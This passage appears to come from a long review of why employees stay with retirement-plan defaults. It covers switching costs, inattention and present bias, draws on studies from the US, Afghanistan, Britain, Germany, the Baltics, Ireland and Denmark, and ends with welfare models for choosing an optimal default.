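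Choukhmane used companies that raised their default contribution rate to test a fixed switching cost against loss aversion and anchoring. Suppose an employee would ideally save 1 percent. If the default is 3 percent, she keeps it because the difference is too small to justify the effort of switching. If the default is 6 percent, she switches to 1 percent. A fixed switching cost therefore predicts that a higher default will *increase* the number of people who save very little. Loss aversion predicts a decrease, because contributions of 4, 5 or 6 percent no longer feel like losses. Anchoring also predicts a decrease, because a higher default leads employees to choose higher rates.

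In the draft, Choukhmane examined 159,216 first-year employees at 86 companies that had raised a default from one positive rate to another. Where the default rose by three percentage points, participation fell by 2.5 points, and the share of employees saving something, but less than the old default, rose by 3.2 points. The published version extends the test to 101 plans that raised their default, alongside 245 that did not. The fall in participation is smaller, at about 1.6 points, while the rise in very low contributions is about the same. Both changes are in the direction we would expect if employees face a switching cost.

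They rest on the behavior of roughly one employee in twenty, all of whom wanted to save little. An anchor may still influence some of the others, but it can't be the main influence on the people whose choices changed with the default. The test also doesn't show what the switching cost consists of. Choukhmane includes form-filling, the price of advice, and the effort of working out the best rate and paying attention, and notes that present bias would magnify all of these.

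Changing the default fund seems to involve a separate and somewhat smaller cost. Choukhmane's *Research*, a page of abstracts, describes a study published with Tim de Silva in February 2026. They used differences in default funds to estimate a $160 cost of adjusting a portfolio. They concluded that 94 percent of investors would want some stocks if investing in them involved no such frictions, which again favors effort over loss aversion as the explanation.

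### Inattention and the Afghan experiment

A saver who isn't thinking about her account won't consider switching, however much she loses by staying. Changes should therefore come in bursts after paydays, letters and reminders, which bring the account to mind. There would be no such bursts if effort were the only obstacle, because a reminder doesn't make the decision any easier.

*Why Do Defaults Affect Behavior?* (Blumenstock, Callen and Ghani, 2018) reports a field experiment designed to tell these causes apart. Roshan, Afghanistan's largest mobile phone operator, offered its employees a savings account funded by deductions from their salaries. A lottery gave each of 949 employees a default contribution rate of either 0 or 5 percent of pay. Separately, it gave each a match of 0, 25 or 50 percent, payable after six months if they had made no withdrawals. Everyone could choose any rate from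 0 to 10 percent, and could change it by telling the human resources department in person or by phone, email or text message.

After two months, 68 percent of the employees with the 5 percent default were contributing, compared with 28 percent of those with the 0 percent default. Blumenstock and colleagues equate this 40-point effect with that of a 50 percent match. Among employees with the 0 percent default, 1 percent contributed without a match, 27 percent with a 25 percent match and 57 percent with a 50 percent match. Among those with the 5 percent default and no match, 48 percent contributed. In these raw shares, the 5 percent default, which cost the employer nothing, raised participation slightly less than the 50 percent match did.

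The experiment's design removed some causes of staying. Staff could see that a lottery had set their rate, so they had no reason to read it as a recommendation. Only 6 of the 472 employees who could have moved to 5 percent deliberately chose it, and most who opted in went straight to the 10 percent maximum. Paperwork was also minimal. Ignorance was uncommon, since 285 of the 295 employees the researchers later reached for a consultation knew both their match and their contribution rate.

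Most of the changes came early. During the enrollment period before the first payday, 326 employees changed their rate. Another 22 did so just after that payday, perhaps because their pay was lower than they had expected, and this was the clearest sign of inattention in the whole study. By the end of February, two months in, almost nobody was still switching. The researchers then tried three ways of moving the people who remained:

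- They phoned a random half of the staff with survey questions about their finances and the account. Of 441 employees, 3 then changed their rate.
- They sent text messages that stated the employee's current rate and the number to call to change it. Of 224 employees, 6 did so.
- They offered a telephone consultation with someone from human resources, who could work out the employee's savings at different rates and make a change on the spot. Of 469 employees, 54 changed their rate.

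The consultation was the only one of the three with much effect, and help with the calculations seems to have been the useful part. Only 95 of the 295 employees who took part in a consultation asked for this help, but they included 47 of the 54 who switched. Employees chose whether to ask, so those already inclined to change may have been more likely to do so. Even with this rather intensive treatment, nearly nine in ten people did not switch.

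To measure present bias, Blumenstock and colleagues had employees choose between real payments on different dates. An employee at the 10th percentile gave the future a weight of 0.67, close to the 0.7 in the worked example, and one at the 90th percentile gave it 1.36. A weight above 1 means extra patience in the present, or noise in the measurement. The more patient employee was 9 percentage points less likely to still be at the default after two months. The link remained after the researchers controlled for salary, education and other traits, but present bias on its own explained only about 1 percent of the variation in who stayed.

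They also varied the timing of the consultation. Of the employees offered an immediate call, 73 percent accepted, compared with 79 percent of those who could have it a week later, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The gap was about 18 percentage points wider among employees with present bias, as expected of people who prefer to put off tedious tasks, but that result weakened once the researchers added a full set of controls.

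Blumenstock and colleagues conclude that the default effect comes largely from the mental effort of working out how much to save, which present bias magnifies. Random assignment makes their 40-point estimate very solid. Their explanation for the effect is plausible but rests on weaker evidence, especially for present bias.

Effort and delay don't fully explain one further result. When the six months ended, the company stopped the match and asked every employee to decide whether to continue, with no default. About 50 percent of those who had started at 5 percent chose to continue, compared with 40 percent of those who had started at zero. Some in the first group had apparently learned they could afford to save. The British job changers showed the opposite pattern, but they had built up pension wealth that reduced their need to save more. Six months of contributions to a phone account would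 hardly have had that effect.

### The default as company advice

Madrian and Shea attributed the behavior at the health company partly to inertia and partly to employees taking the default as investment advice from their employer. American employers choose their defaults deliberately, so a new hire who knows little about funds might reasonably assume that the benefits department knows more.

A switching cost affects only people who have the default, but advice can also influence an employee who has already made the effort to change something. At the health company, some new hires changed their contribution rate but left everything in the default money market fund, which few earlier hires had chosen as their only fund. These people had contacted the plan, so inaction alone doesn't explain why they kept the fund.

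Effort might explain this, however. Choosing a contribution rate meant picking one number, while choosing investments meant comparing nine funds, so an employee could manage the first and give up on the second. The separate $160 cost of changing a portfolio makes this more believable. The figures from the health company are therefore consistent with implied advice, but they don't establish how many employees took the default as advice.

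The Afghan experiment doesn't settle the matter either. It produced a 40-point effect with no implied advice, so a default can keep people in place without looking like a recommendation. The effect might still be larger when an employer has evidently chosen the default with care. Choukhmane's test is also less decisive than it first appears. If employees take a 6 percent default to mean that they ought to save more, a higher default should reduce the number who save very little, but that number rose. If they instead feel uneasy about departing from the company's choice, whatever the rate, their unease works like a fixed switching cost and is already part of the $250.

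### Cost, inattention or delay

Researchers broadly agree that something like a switching cost exists, but disagree about how much effort, inattention and delay each contribute to it.

American data support the delay explanation. In *Who is a passive saver under opt-in and auto-enrollment?*, Goda, Levy and colleagues (2020) linked employer retirement account records to a survey that measured people's patience, present bias and financial knowledge. Financial literacy helped predict who made active choices under the opt-in system, while present bias was the most significant behavioral predictor of contributions under automatic enrollment. The same person might therefore be passive under one system and active under the other. These are correlations, though, and people with strong present bias may differ from their colleagues in ways the survey didn't measure.

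The case against inattention rests heavily on evidence from Afghanistan, gathered under unusual conditions. Every employee had received an hour of training on the account a few weeks earlier and got a text message each payday showing the contribution. By the time the reminders went out, the people most easily persuaded to change their rates had already done so. The failure of reminders in Kabul is therefore weak evidence about an American in her third year at a company, who may not have looked at her pension since her first week.

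The three causes also imply different losses for the people who stay. Someone who stays only because switching takes effort loses less than *k* in total, since otherwise she would have switched. A naive procrastinator can lose many times *k*, a little each month, and an inattentive saver can lose any amount. Measuring these losses would help identify the cause, but a researcher would first need to know each saver's preferred rate, which passive savers have not revealed. Bernheim and colleagues modeled opt-out costs, procrastination, inattention and anchoring, and found that the best default and the size of its benefits depended on which theory they assumed.

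Records of people who leave are more informative, because each cause of staying responds to a different intervention. Reminders should work on inattentive savers, simpler procedures on those deterred by the effort, and firm deadlines on those who are putting off leaving.

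## When savers leave the default

Savers leave a default in large numbers when it is far from what they want, when leaving is easy and staying benefits them little, or when leaving lets them take cash. Most of the persistence described so far comes from American plans with a low default contribution rate, an employer match and money that workers can't easily withdraw. Other employers and governments have changed one or more of those conditions, and in some cases most people then opted out.

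### A 12 percent default

Beshears and colleagues studied a British firm that enrolled new employees at 12 percent of pay, twice the highest default in earlier research. They followed 671 people who joined between July 2006 and July 2007 and stayed at least a year. Only 35 percent had never changed the rate after three months, and only 25 percent after twelve. In plans with lower defaults, about half of employees still have the default rate after a year.

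The firm's matching rule made 12 percent a poor rate for nearly everyone. The firm paid nothing on the first 12 percent of salary an employee saved and matched the next 6 percent in full. An employee on the median salary of £28,700 who saved 12 percent for two years would put in £6,888 and receive nothing from the firm. If she saved 6 percent in the first year and 18 percent in the second, she would put in the same amount and receive £1,722.

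Nearly three-quarters of the employees who opted out of the 12 percent default chose a lower rate. Of the whole sample, 31 percent chose 4 percent, the lowest rate the plan normally allowed, and another 10 percent chose 18 percent, which earned the full match. Hardly anyone chose a nearby rate such as 11 or 13 percent. On the median salary, the difference between saving 12 and 4 percent was about £191 a month before tax, so employees who disliked the default were reminded of it every payday.

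The same people were less likely to change the default investments, a mix of bonds and shares. Although they had eleven funds to choose from, 66 percent kept the default mix throughout the first year. Of all employees, 48 percent changed only their contribution rate, 7 percent changed only their investments, 27 percent changed both and 18 percent changed neither. More than half the sample would therefore count as active savers by one measure and passive by the other.

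This contrast within one workforce makes it unlikely that so many people left the 12 percent rate just because the firm had hired unusually attentive savers. Beshears and colleagues suggest that employees had some idea of how much they wanted to save but much less idea of how to divide the money between funds, so they relied on the firm's choice of funds. That seems plausible, because someone can judge a contribution rate by how much money she has left at the end of the month but has no similar way to notice that she owns too many bonds. The default mix may also have suited many employees better than the default rate did. We can't tell from the records which explanation is right, and both may be.

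Low earners left the 12 percent rate more slowly than higher earners. Within the year, 69 percent of employees with salaries at or below the median changed it, compared with 79 percent of those above the median. The low earners who changed their rate moved further from 12 percent, by 6.9 percentage points on average, compared with 6.0 for higher earners. This suggests that the slower departure was not a sign that 12 percent suited low earners better.

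People who changed their rate may differ from those who kept it, so the researchers add an argument that covers both groups. They assume that nobody's ideal rate is exactly 12 percent, and that people are more likely to leave the default the further it is from their ideal, in the same way for everyone. At this firm, a larger share of high earners than of low earners had moved by one point or less, by two points or less, and so on up to the largest possible move. Under these assumptions, that could happen only if a larger share of high earners had an ideal rate within each of those distances. But everyone's ideal lies within the largest distance, so both shares must be 100 percent there, which is a contradiction. Something other than distance must therefore have kept low earners at the default.

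Beshears and colleagues suspect procrastination or a lack of financial expertise. But the same pattern could arise without either if switching takes everyone the same effort, since that effort is less worthwhile for someone with a small paycheck. High earners also had a stronger reason to switch because they could more easily afford to save above 12 percent and collect the match.

The study covers a single firm and has no comparison group of employees who had to opt in. It also leaves out employees who quit the plan entirely, though the company that supplied the data said there were very few. So the study is much better evidence about how people adjust an unsuitable arrangement than about how many end it.

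### Scheduled increases

In *Smaller than We Thought?*, Choi and colleagues looked at whether auto-escalation raised employees' contribution rates on the scheduled dates at 21 American firms. On average, 43 percent of employees accepted the first increase, 36 percent the second and 29 percent the third. The study counted employees who refused one increase and later rejoined the schedule as accepting again, so the decline doesn't simply come from treating early refusals as permanent.

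Shlomo Benartzi, Ehud Peleg and Richard Thaler had earlier found that about 85 percent accepted the scheduled increases. Most of their data ended in 2005, before the first increases were due in 2006, so they could see who had refused in advance but mostly not who refused at the last moment. Vanguard's records cover the scheduled dates and show acceptance rates of 63, 63 and 60 percent. Choi and colleagues suggest that employees in their own sample may have been more aware of the dates.

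Acceptance rates also depend on how the plan's administrator treats people who change their contribution rate. Vanguard asks them whether they want further automatic increases and preselects their previous answer. Voya and Empower stop the increases for anyone who changes the rate. Two savers with the same wishes could therefore end up with different settings under different administrators.

Some employees who appear to have refused an increase were already saving at or above the maximum rate, where their plan's scheduled increases stop, so they had no increase to accept. At one firm, only 17 percent of all employees had an increase on the first scheduled date, compared with 43 percent of those below the plan's 6 percent maximum. At two other firms, excluding employees at or above the maximum made little difference, and only 31 percent of those below it accepted.

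In Britain, the minimum contribution under the national system rose from 2 to 5 and then to 8 percent of pay, with no significant increase in the number of people leaving. British workers appear to have been far more accepting of increases than workers in the American plans, who could refuse an increase and keep everything else. But the British default was also the lowest rate allowed, so a worker who objected to the increase had to leave the plan altogether. Leaving also became more expensive, because the employer contribution the worker would lose rose from 1 to 2 and then to 3 percent of pay.

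The same difference could affect how people treat the mandates they give AI agents. American savers often refuse a single contribution increase, which is closer to overriding a standing instruction than to revoking it. If owners have no convenient way to override an agent's purchases, a low revocation rate may mean only that they would rather keep the whole arrangement than lose it.

### How much extra saving remains

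For their main analysis, Choi and colleagues used nine firms that introduced automatic enrollment, auto-escalation or both between 2005 and 2011. They compared 62,430 people who joined in the year after the change with 55,937 who joined in the year before. For each person, they calculated the constant contribution rate that would have left her with the same retirement savings when she left the job, assuming a 5 percent annual return. The average of these rates includes people who left after a few months as well as those who stayed for years.

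The resulting "steady-state" effects are how much a policy would add to saving if it applied at every job and people behaved the same way at each new employer. Automatic enrollment raised saving by 0.6 percent of income. Adding auto-escalation to a plan that already had automatic enrollment raised it by 0.2 percent of income, and introducing both together raised it by 0.8 percent. For someone who earns $50,000, 0.6 percent is $300 a year.

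At the four firms that introduced only automatic enrollment, a projection based on first-year behavior gives an effect of 2.0 percent of income. The estimate falls to about 1.5 percent when the researchers use five years of data and subtract the matching money that departing employees forfeited. It falls to 0.7 percent when they include withdrawals, and to 0.6 percent when they adjust for differences in pay, age, sex and length of service between the two groups.

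Between 43 and 90 percent of employees, depending on the firm, left their jobs within five years. Someone who leaves before the first escalation date never gets an increase, and someone who leaves later may start again at a lower contribution rate in the next job. At four of the nine firms, employees who left within three years also forfeited all of the employer's contributions.

Withdrawals then remove much of what is left. On average, departing employees took 42 percent of their balances as cash. The rules at the time allowed an employer to close a former employee's account without her consent if it held less than $1,000, and send her a check. Automatic enrollment creates many such accounts. An employee who earns $25,000 and saves 3 percent contributes $750 in a year. If she leaves then, the same inaction that got her enrolled may lead to her savings being cashed out.

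Forced payments are only part of the explanation, because employers could not simply cash out larger accounts. Employees withdrew around half of balances just above $1,000 and about 35 percent of those between $10,000 and $20,000. Changing jobs interrupts the payroll deduction, makes the money available and gives people a reason to think about the account, and many then spend some of it.

Another reason auto-escalation has a small effect is that most of the people who accepted the automatic increases would apparently have saved more anyway. Employees who joined before it began raised their own contribution rates at a similar pace. The 0.2 percent estimate is rather fragile. It comes from two firms, and it was 0.7 percent before the researchers adjusted for differences between the groups. When they assumed that acceptance was as high as at Vanguard, the adjusted estimate rose to 0.9 percent,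 which is still modest.

The same data show that savers are less passive than the share at the default rate at any one time suggests. At the firms that introduced only automatic enrollment, about half of the employees still there after five years had stayed in the plan but changed their contribution rate at least twice since their fourth month. About a third had changed it at least three times.

### Germany's mini-jobs

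In 2013, Germany changed the default for about the simplest pension decision a worker can face, whether to contribute to the public pension from a "mini-job". Mini-jobs have very low pay, capped at €400 a month until the end of 2012 and €450 from 2013. Before the change, workers had to opt in. Since then, Germany has enrolled everyone who starts a mini-job unless they opt out.

Bucher-Koenen, Wallossek and Winter (2026), in *Opt-in or Opt-out*, used pension records on 92,806 people who started mini-jobs between 2011 and 2016. About 6 percent contributed in their first month before the change, and 29 percent did afterwards. The researchers estimate that the new default raised participation by 23 percentage points. Still, about 70 percent of new workers opted out immediately, compared with about 15 percent in their first month at the American health company.

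German workers could opt out by completing a one-page form with their name, social security number and signature. They did not have to choose a contribution rate or fund. The employer paid 15 percent of their wages into the pension system whether or not they opted out, so they lost no match by leaving. Most workers opted out, even though the decision was binding for as long as they had the job.

They also had little to gain by staying. In 2013, a worker who earned €450 a month contributed €17.55 of it, or about €211 over the year. That year's contributions raised her eventual pension by €0.93 a month. At 2013 values, she would need about 227 months of retirement (211 ÷ 0.93), or almost 19 years, to get her money back, even before allowing for the wait until her pension began. During the study period, a German woman aged 65 could expect to live another 21 years and a man another 18, so many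 workers could expect to do little better than recover their contributions.

Many workers evidently understood what they were choosing, since the default had less effect on those with more reason to leave. The effect was about 14 points smaller for workers with especially low earnings, who had to top up their contributions to a minimum amount. It was about 9 points larger for people within a year of qualifying for a type of pension, such as early retirement after 35 years of contributions, because a few more months of full credit could be very valuable to them.

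Bucher-Koenen and colleagues also followed 10,376 people who started one mini-job before the change and another after it. About 63 percent did not contribute under either rule, and 2 percent always contributed. Only 17 percent followed the default each time, contributing under the opt-out rule but not under the opt-in rule. The remaining 18 percent showed no consistent pattern.

People who followed the default did not always know they had. In a linked survey of 821 workers, 24 percent were wrong at least once about whether they were contributing. The default effect was about 21 percentage points for workers who always knew their status and about 41 points for the others. In another part of the survey, roughly half of those who stayed enrolled lived in households with nothing left to save at the end of the month. Workers in such households were no more likely to opt out than workers with money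 to spare.

The researchers conclude that inattention is the main remaining explanation for inertia in this setting, because opting out is easy and employees have no reason to read the default as investment advice. However, filling out a form still takes some effort, and some workers may have stayed because they had little to gain by leaving. Someone who expected to keep a mini-job for six months would save only about €105 in contributions by opting out. Since most people did opt out, they probably valued avoiding that effort at much less than the few hundred dollars estimated for American plans.

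This is the pension case closest to an agent mandate with a one-tap cancel button. It suggests that an easy exit can weaken a default when people see little benefit in staying, though those who don't know they have the arrangement may keep it.

### Cash for leaving in Estonia and Lithuania

Estonia and Lithuania both have a "second pillar", an individual retirement account on top of the state pension. Estonia's was compulsory for younger workers until a 2021 reform made it voluntary and let members withdraw their savings early. We can't infer anything about inertia from those workers' membership before the reform, because they could not opt out.

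Many Estonian savers left when they got the choice. Mečkovski (2026), in *Larger SODRA reserve is not a basis for new long-term liabilities*, an analysis from Lithuania's state audit office, reports that 20 percent of members withdrew in the first phase. The total later reached 37 percent, according to Reinson and Dambe (2026), in *Designing Better Pensions in the Baltics*.

Ease of exit can't explain the withdrawals. Estonians had to wait three to five months for their money, could cancel in the meantime, and owed income tax on what they withdrew. In one survey, the tax was the most common reason people gave for not withdrawing. But supporters of the reform campaigned effectively with the slogan "your money is burning", and a well-known former banker endorsed the message. Many funds really had charged high fees and earned poor returns. Reinson and Dambe report that people with low trust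 in institutions were more likely to withdraw, whatever their income, education or family size.

Lithuania used to enroll workers in its second pension pillar automatically, so many of them joined by default. Members gained a general right to leave only in 2026. According to *Reform approved*, from Lithuania's Ministry of Social Security and Labour, they can withdraw between January 1, 2026 and December 31, 2027. The same reform ended automatic enrollment.

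In the first three months, 515,000 people, or 37 percent of members, made a full withdrawal. Another 65,400 left because of illness or approaching retirement, or took out a quarter of their savings. LRT's *About 40% of Lithuanians withdraw private pension savings after reform* (2026) reports these counts from the pension fund association. Mečkovski's figure from the state audit office, nearly 40 percent, is consistent with them.

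The number leaving then fell quickly. Another 115,700 people left in the second quarter (Vakarų ekspresas, *Pensijų fondus palikus pusei dalyvių, žinutė liekantiems*, 2026) and just over 52,000 in the third (Lrytas, *Iš antrosios pensijų pakopos pasitraukė dar apie 52 tūkst. žmonių*, 2026). By the end of September, 46 percent of members had decided to leave. About 730,000 people were still saving, down from 1.4 million before the reform.

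The money was a strong attraction. Early leavers received about €5,600 each on average, €2,700 from their own contributions and €2,900 from investment returns, according to bb.lv's *Half a million Lithuanians withdrew their pensions* (2026). The rest of a leaver's account goes to Sodra, the state social insurance fund, and becomes credit toward her state pension. The €5,600 was already hers, but leaving lets her spend it now instead of in old age. Present bias helps keep American savers at the default, but in Lithuania the cash arrives soon after the effort of leaving, so the same bias encourages people to leave.

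Withdrawal rates in Lithuania were highest among people aged 25 to 35 and those who earned around the average wage, according to a Sodra official quoted in The Baltic Times' *Younger people lead withdrawals from private pensions in Lithuania, says official* (2026). In American plans, however, young workers are among the most likely to keep the default contribution rate, so young people are not always passive about pensions. A 30-year-old who leaves her savings alone may wait another 35 years for them, which gives her more reason than her older colleagues to take an early payment.

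Reinson and Dambe worry that the urgency of a two-year limit leads some people to leave who would otherwise have stayed. The timing so far doesn't fit that explanation well. A deadline usually produces a rush near the end, but most people who have left Lithuania's system did so in the first three months, with 21 months to go. They may have feared that politicians would change the rules again, or wanted to leave for years. A second rush before the end of 2027 would be better evidence that the deadline leads people to leave.

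The share of Lithuanian savers who left fell each quarter. At least 37 percent of all members left in the first quarter, after which about 875,000 were still saving. About 13 percent of those savers left in the second quarter, and about 7 percent of the remainder left in the third. The people most eager to leave went early, and those who remain are either content or slower to act. Someone projecting the first-quarter rate forward would have expected fewer than 360,000 savers by the end of September, about half the actual number.

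These are still not ordinary opt-out rates, because many Lithuanians who disliked the plan had to wait to leave and then left together. When people can leave a plan at any time, those who dislike it leave gradually over many years. The reform also gave some people a reason to join. By mid-June, almost 20,000 had signed new second-pillar contracts, according to Diena.lt's *„Sodra“: šiemet sudaryta beveik 20 tūkst. naujų antros pakopos pensijų kaupimo sutarčių* (2026).

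### Ireland's first opt-out window

Ireland introduced automatic enrollment in January 2026, but workers could not opt out at first. By early June, the state had enrolled almost 770,000 people, as The Irish Times reported in *Few workers think pension auto-enrolment scheme will see them through retirement* (2026). Workers could first leave in July and August, and more than 29,000 did, less than 4 percent of the 800,000 then enrolled, according to The Irish Times' *More than 29,000 workers opt out of auto-enrolment pension during two-month window* (2026).

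Some of the 800,000 had joined only recently and may not yet have been able to leave, so the share among those who could leave may be slightly higher. Even so, it is far below both the first-month rate at the American health company and the German rate.

Irish workers had already been paying in for six months when the opt-out window opened, and those who most disliked the scheme had to remember to leave within two months. Employers and the state also add to Irish workers' savings, giving them a better reason to stay than most German mini-jobbers had. Those who left also had little cash to collect. Participants had saved just over €500 million in total by then, or roughly €625 each, about a ninth of the average early payment in Lithuania. We can't tell from a single opt-out figure which of these differences mattered most.

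The share of savers who stay in a pension scheme doesn't show how many wanted to stay. *Strong early commitment in new pension scheme, survey shows* (Offaly Independent, 2026) reports that at least eight in ten people in a July survey were willing to remain in the scheme. If close to two in ten were unwilling or unsure, most of them stayed in too.

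## What a low opt-out rate reveals about people's wishes

A low opt-out rate shows that few people changed the default, but not how many of the others wanted it. Four colleagues who all still contribute the default 3 percent may have stayed for different reasons. One has looked at her budget and wants to save 3 percent. Another would prefer 5 percent but thinks the change isn't worth an hour of his time. The third has never opened a letter about the plan. The fourth read everything, found it confusing and concluded that the company must have had a good reason for choosing 3 percent.

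Trust in the default seems to matter more for investments than for contribution rates. *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions* (Carroll, Choi and colleagues, 2009) notes that after the American health company began automatic enrollment, employees whom it had not automatically enrolled also moved their savings toward the default fund. Nobody had placed them in that fund, so inertia can't explain the move. The same employees did not move disproportionately toward the default contribution rate.

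### Two ways to reach 5 percent

Someone who opts out has to review the setting and then change it, so

opt-out rate = share who review the setting × share of reviewers who change it

Suppose two companies both have an opt-out rate of 5 percent. At the first, everyone reviews the default, and 5 percent object and change it. At the second, only 10 percent review it, but half of them object and change it. So 95 percent of people at the first company have considered the default and accepted it, compared with only 5 percent at the second, where 90 percent have expressed no view.

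If those 90 percent would all accept the default on reflection, only 5 percent of the second company's employees object to it. If they would split as the reviewers did, 50 percent object, and if they would all reject it, 95 percent do. More generally, when a share *r* of employees reviews the default and a share *c* of reviewers changes it, the share who object is between *rc* and *rc* + (1 − *r*). Without an estimate of *r*, an opt-out rate is therefore compatible with almost any amount of dissatisfaction.

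Overrides of AI agents have the same problem, since Schrage's finance chief may have studied all seventeen recommendations or opened only two.

Login records would give only a rough idea of how many people review a setting, because people log in for other reasons and can look at a page without thinking about it. It would be better to require a random sample of employees to review the default. At the first company, about 5 percent of them would change it. At the second, the figure could be anywhere from 5 to 95 percent, and it would show what the majority who had not opted out wanted.

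The formula also works only if reviewers who object go on to act, and they often don't. Carroll and colleagues looked at 1,503 employees who had not joined their company's 401(k) plan and were mailed a survey about how much they should ideally be saving and when, if ever, they planned to enroll. Of the 123 who replied, four (3.3 percent) enrolled in the next four months, compared with 3.7 percent of those who did not reply. Four people are too few for a precise comparison, but answering questions about the plan clearly didn't lead many employees to join it.

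### Why reviewers may differ from everyone else

Danish evidence suggests that people who haven't reviewed a setting wouldn't necessarily choose as the reviewers did. In *Active vs. Passive Decisions and Crowd-Out in Retirement Savings Accounts*, Chetty, Friedman and colleagues (2014) used 41 million observations of the Danish population's savings to estimate that at least 85 percent of people respond passively to automatic contributions. When an employer or the government paid more into these people's pensions, they left their own contributions and their other savings unchanged.

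Part of the evidence comes from people who changed jobs. When a worker moved to a firm that paid one krone more into her pension, her total saving rose by about 0.8 kroner, even if she could have offset the increase by contributing less herself. The effect lasted at least ten years.

A change in tax rules gave a similar result. In 1999 the government cut the subsidy for one type of pension account by 14 øre per krone for people in the top tax bracket. Of those already contributing, 19 percent reacted, mostly by stopping, and 81 percent did not change their contributions. Chetty and colleagues count the 81 percent as passive because they reason that anyone who had weighed the new subsidy would have made at least a small adjustment. But if making any change takes a fixed amount of effort, a small adjustment may not be worth it, so some of these people may have looked at the new rules and decided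 to do nothing. The researchers don't commit to one cause, and "passive" here covers procrastination and ignorance as well as a deliberate decision to save effort.

According to Chetty and colleagues, Danes who were wealthier, older or trained in economics reacted more to the subsidy and were more likely to offset automatic contributions. The passive savers were the least prepared for retirement. If the people who review their settings at the second company resemble the active savers, their choices may be a poor guide to what their lower-paid colleagues need.

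The objection rate among people who review a setting could be higher or lower than it would be if everyone reviewed it, and it is hard to predict which. People often review a setting because something about it bothers them, which would make the rate too high. But the people a bad setting would hurt most may also be the least likely to review it, which would make the rate too low.

### Active choice as a test

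An employer can avoid this problem by making everyone decide. Carroll and colleagues studied a large American financial services company that did this more or less by accident. Until November 1997, it gave new full-time employees a form on which they had to say, within 30 days, whether they wanted to join the 401(k) plan. The company didn't penalize those who ignored the form but left them out of the plan, though it didn't advertise this. Only 5 percent failed to return the form, probably because it came with legally required forms and the human resources department sent reminders.

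The company then switched to a telephone system and gave new employees a number they could call at any time to join, which made staying out of the plan the default. The researchers compared 2,231 people hired in the first seven months of 1997 with 2,349 hired in the same months of 1998.

| Months since hire | Lead of the active-choice group in enrollment |
|---|---|
| 3 | 28 percentage points (69% against 41%) |
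| 24 | 17 percentage points |
| 42 | 5 percentage points |

The opt-in group took 30 months to reach the enrollment rate that the active-choice group had after three. Under the opt-in system, 59 percent of employees had not joined after three months. Assuming the two groups wanted the same things, nearly half of those employees (28 of the 59 percentage points) would have joined if the company had made them decide. The 59 percent figure would therefore greatly overstate how many people didn't want to save.

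Employees who had to choose by a deadline showed little sign of choosing carelessly. Their initial contribution rates were similar, on average, to those that comparable opt-in employees had reached after 30 months. The rates also varied less once the researchers took account of pay, age, sex and marital status, although Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that this could also mean people made less use of what they knew about their own circumstances. The active-choice group did not drop out of the plan more often afterwards.

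The comparison has some weaknesses. The company replaced paper with telephones at the same time, and the researchers can't separate the effect of that change. It also made the plan more attractive by adding loans and new funds, which should have raised enrollment in the later group and made the gap look smaller. The earlier group believed that anyone who missed the 30-day window would have to wait until the following January. This may have hurried some people, but it can't explain a gap that was still 17 points after two years.

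The experiment also tested people whose default was to stay *out* of a plan. To learn whether automatically enrolled savers want to stay in, an employer would have to ask them. The Afghan phone company came close when it asked its staff, at the end of the experiment, whether they wanted to keep saving. But it had just stopped matching their contributions, so some of those who declined may have been rejecting the new terms rather than the arrangement they'd had.

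Active choice can make people decide at an inconvenient moment, whereas a default lets them wait for a better one. In Carroll and colleagues' model, active choice is still the best system when people procrastinate a lot and their ideal savings rates differ widely. They would not use it for choosing funds, because many employees know too little about funds to have a useful opinion and a well-chosen default is likely to serve them better.

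### Whether the people who stay are worse off

We can know who objects to a default without knowing how much it harms them. Economists usually assume that people choose what is best for them, but that assumption gives contradictory answers when the same person would save 3 percent under one default and nothing under another.

Bernheim and colleagues treat such contradictions cautiously. They first set aside choices in which a person misunderstood the options. They then count one option as better than another only if she would never choose the second when the first was available. Where her choices conflict, they report a range of possible gains or losses.

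One study of pension defaults found that "virtually any default contribution rate may be optimal," depending on the theory of inertia and the view of welfare. It found reasonably robust arguments for only two defaults. If workers stay with the default because of effort, procrastination or inattention, the best default tends to be the highest rate that the employer matches. When the match is generous, a default of zero can cost workers 2 percent of earnings or more. If they stay because of anchoring, and we judge their welfare by what they would choose without an anchor, their welfare hardly varies with the default. The best default is then zero, because higher contributions cost employers and the government money.

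Goldin and Reck (2020), in *Optimal Defaults with Normative Ambiguity*, reduce much of the disagreement to one number. Suppose a saver would gain $200 by changing her rate but stays, because she acts as if the change would cost her $250. Goldin and Reck call this the "as-if" cost, γ, and write π for the share of it that is a real loss to her. She switches only if her gain exceeds γ, but she would be better off switching whenever it exceeds πγ. The value of π depends on why she stays:

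| Why she acts as if switching costs $250 | π | Real cost | Result of staying |
|---|---|---|---|
| The effort is worth $250 to avoid | 1 | $250 | $50 better off |
| She has present bias, knows it, and gives the future a weight of 0.7 | 0.7 | $175 | $25 worse off |
| She favors whatever is already in place | 0 | $0 | $200 worse off |
| It never occurred to her to look | 0 | $0 | $200 worse off |

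The last row is debatable because paying attention can itself be a burden, which would put π above zero. A saver who mistakes the default for expert advice resembles the saver in the third row, provided the default contains no useful information about her situation.

Researchers can estimate γ from people's behavior, but Goldin and Reck doubt that any convincing test could reveal π, and the best policy depends on it. At the firm whose records they use, if the real cost is below 8 percent of the as-if cost, or about $160 for the median employee, the firm should make everyone choose. If the real cost is higher, the firm should pick the default that the fewest people leave, which there is the rate that earns the full match. The $160 figure implies an as-if cost of around $2,000, far above Choukhmane's estimate, so it may not apply elsewhere. The best policy would still depend on π if γ were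 smaller.

### The rule of minimizing opt-outs

In 2003 Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed that employers choose the default that the fewest people opt out of. If that rule were always right, a low opt-out rate would at least suggest that the employer had chosen the default well.

In *Optimal Default Options*, Bernheim and Mueller Gastell (2020) defended the rule as approximately right in general, but their 2024 revision attaches more conditions. Their reasoning starts from the people who accept a given default. Each of them avoids the cost of opting out, *k*, but incurs a loss that grows with the square of the distance between the default rate and her ideal. Without bias, people accept the default until this loss reaches *k*. The average loss among everyone who accepts is one-third of *k*, because the average height of a parabola between its lowest point and the cutoff is a third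 of its height at the cutoff.

With a *k* of $250, the average person who accepts the default avoids $250 of effort and loses about $83, so she is $167 better off than if she had opted out. Minimizing opt-outs then makes sense. Present bias changes the calculation, since people with a weight of β on the future accept the default until the loss reaches *k*/β. The average net gain becomes

*k* × (1 − 1/(3β))

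It is still $131 at a β of 0.7, but at 0.25 it is −$83, and the best default is the one that leads the most people to opt out. The turning point is a β of one-third.

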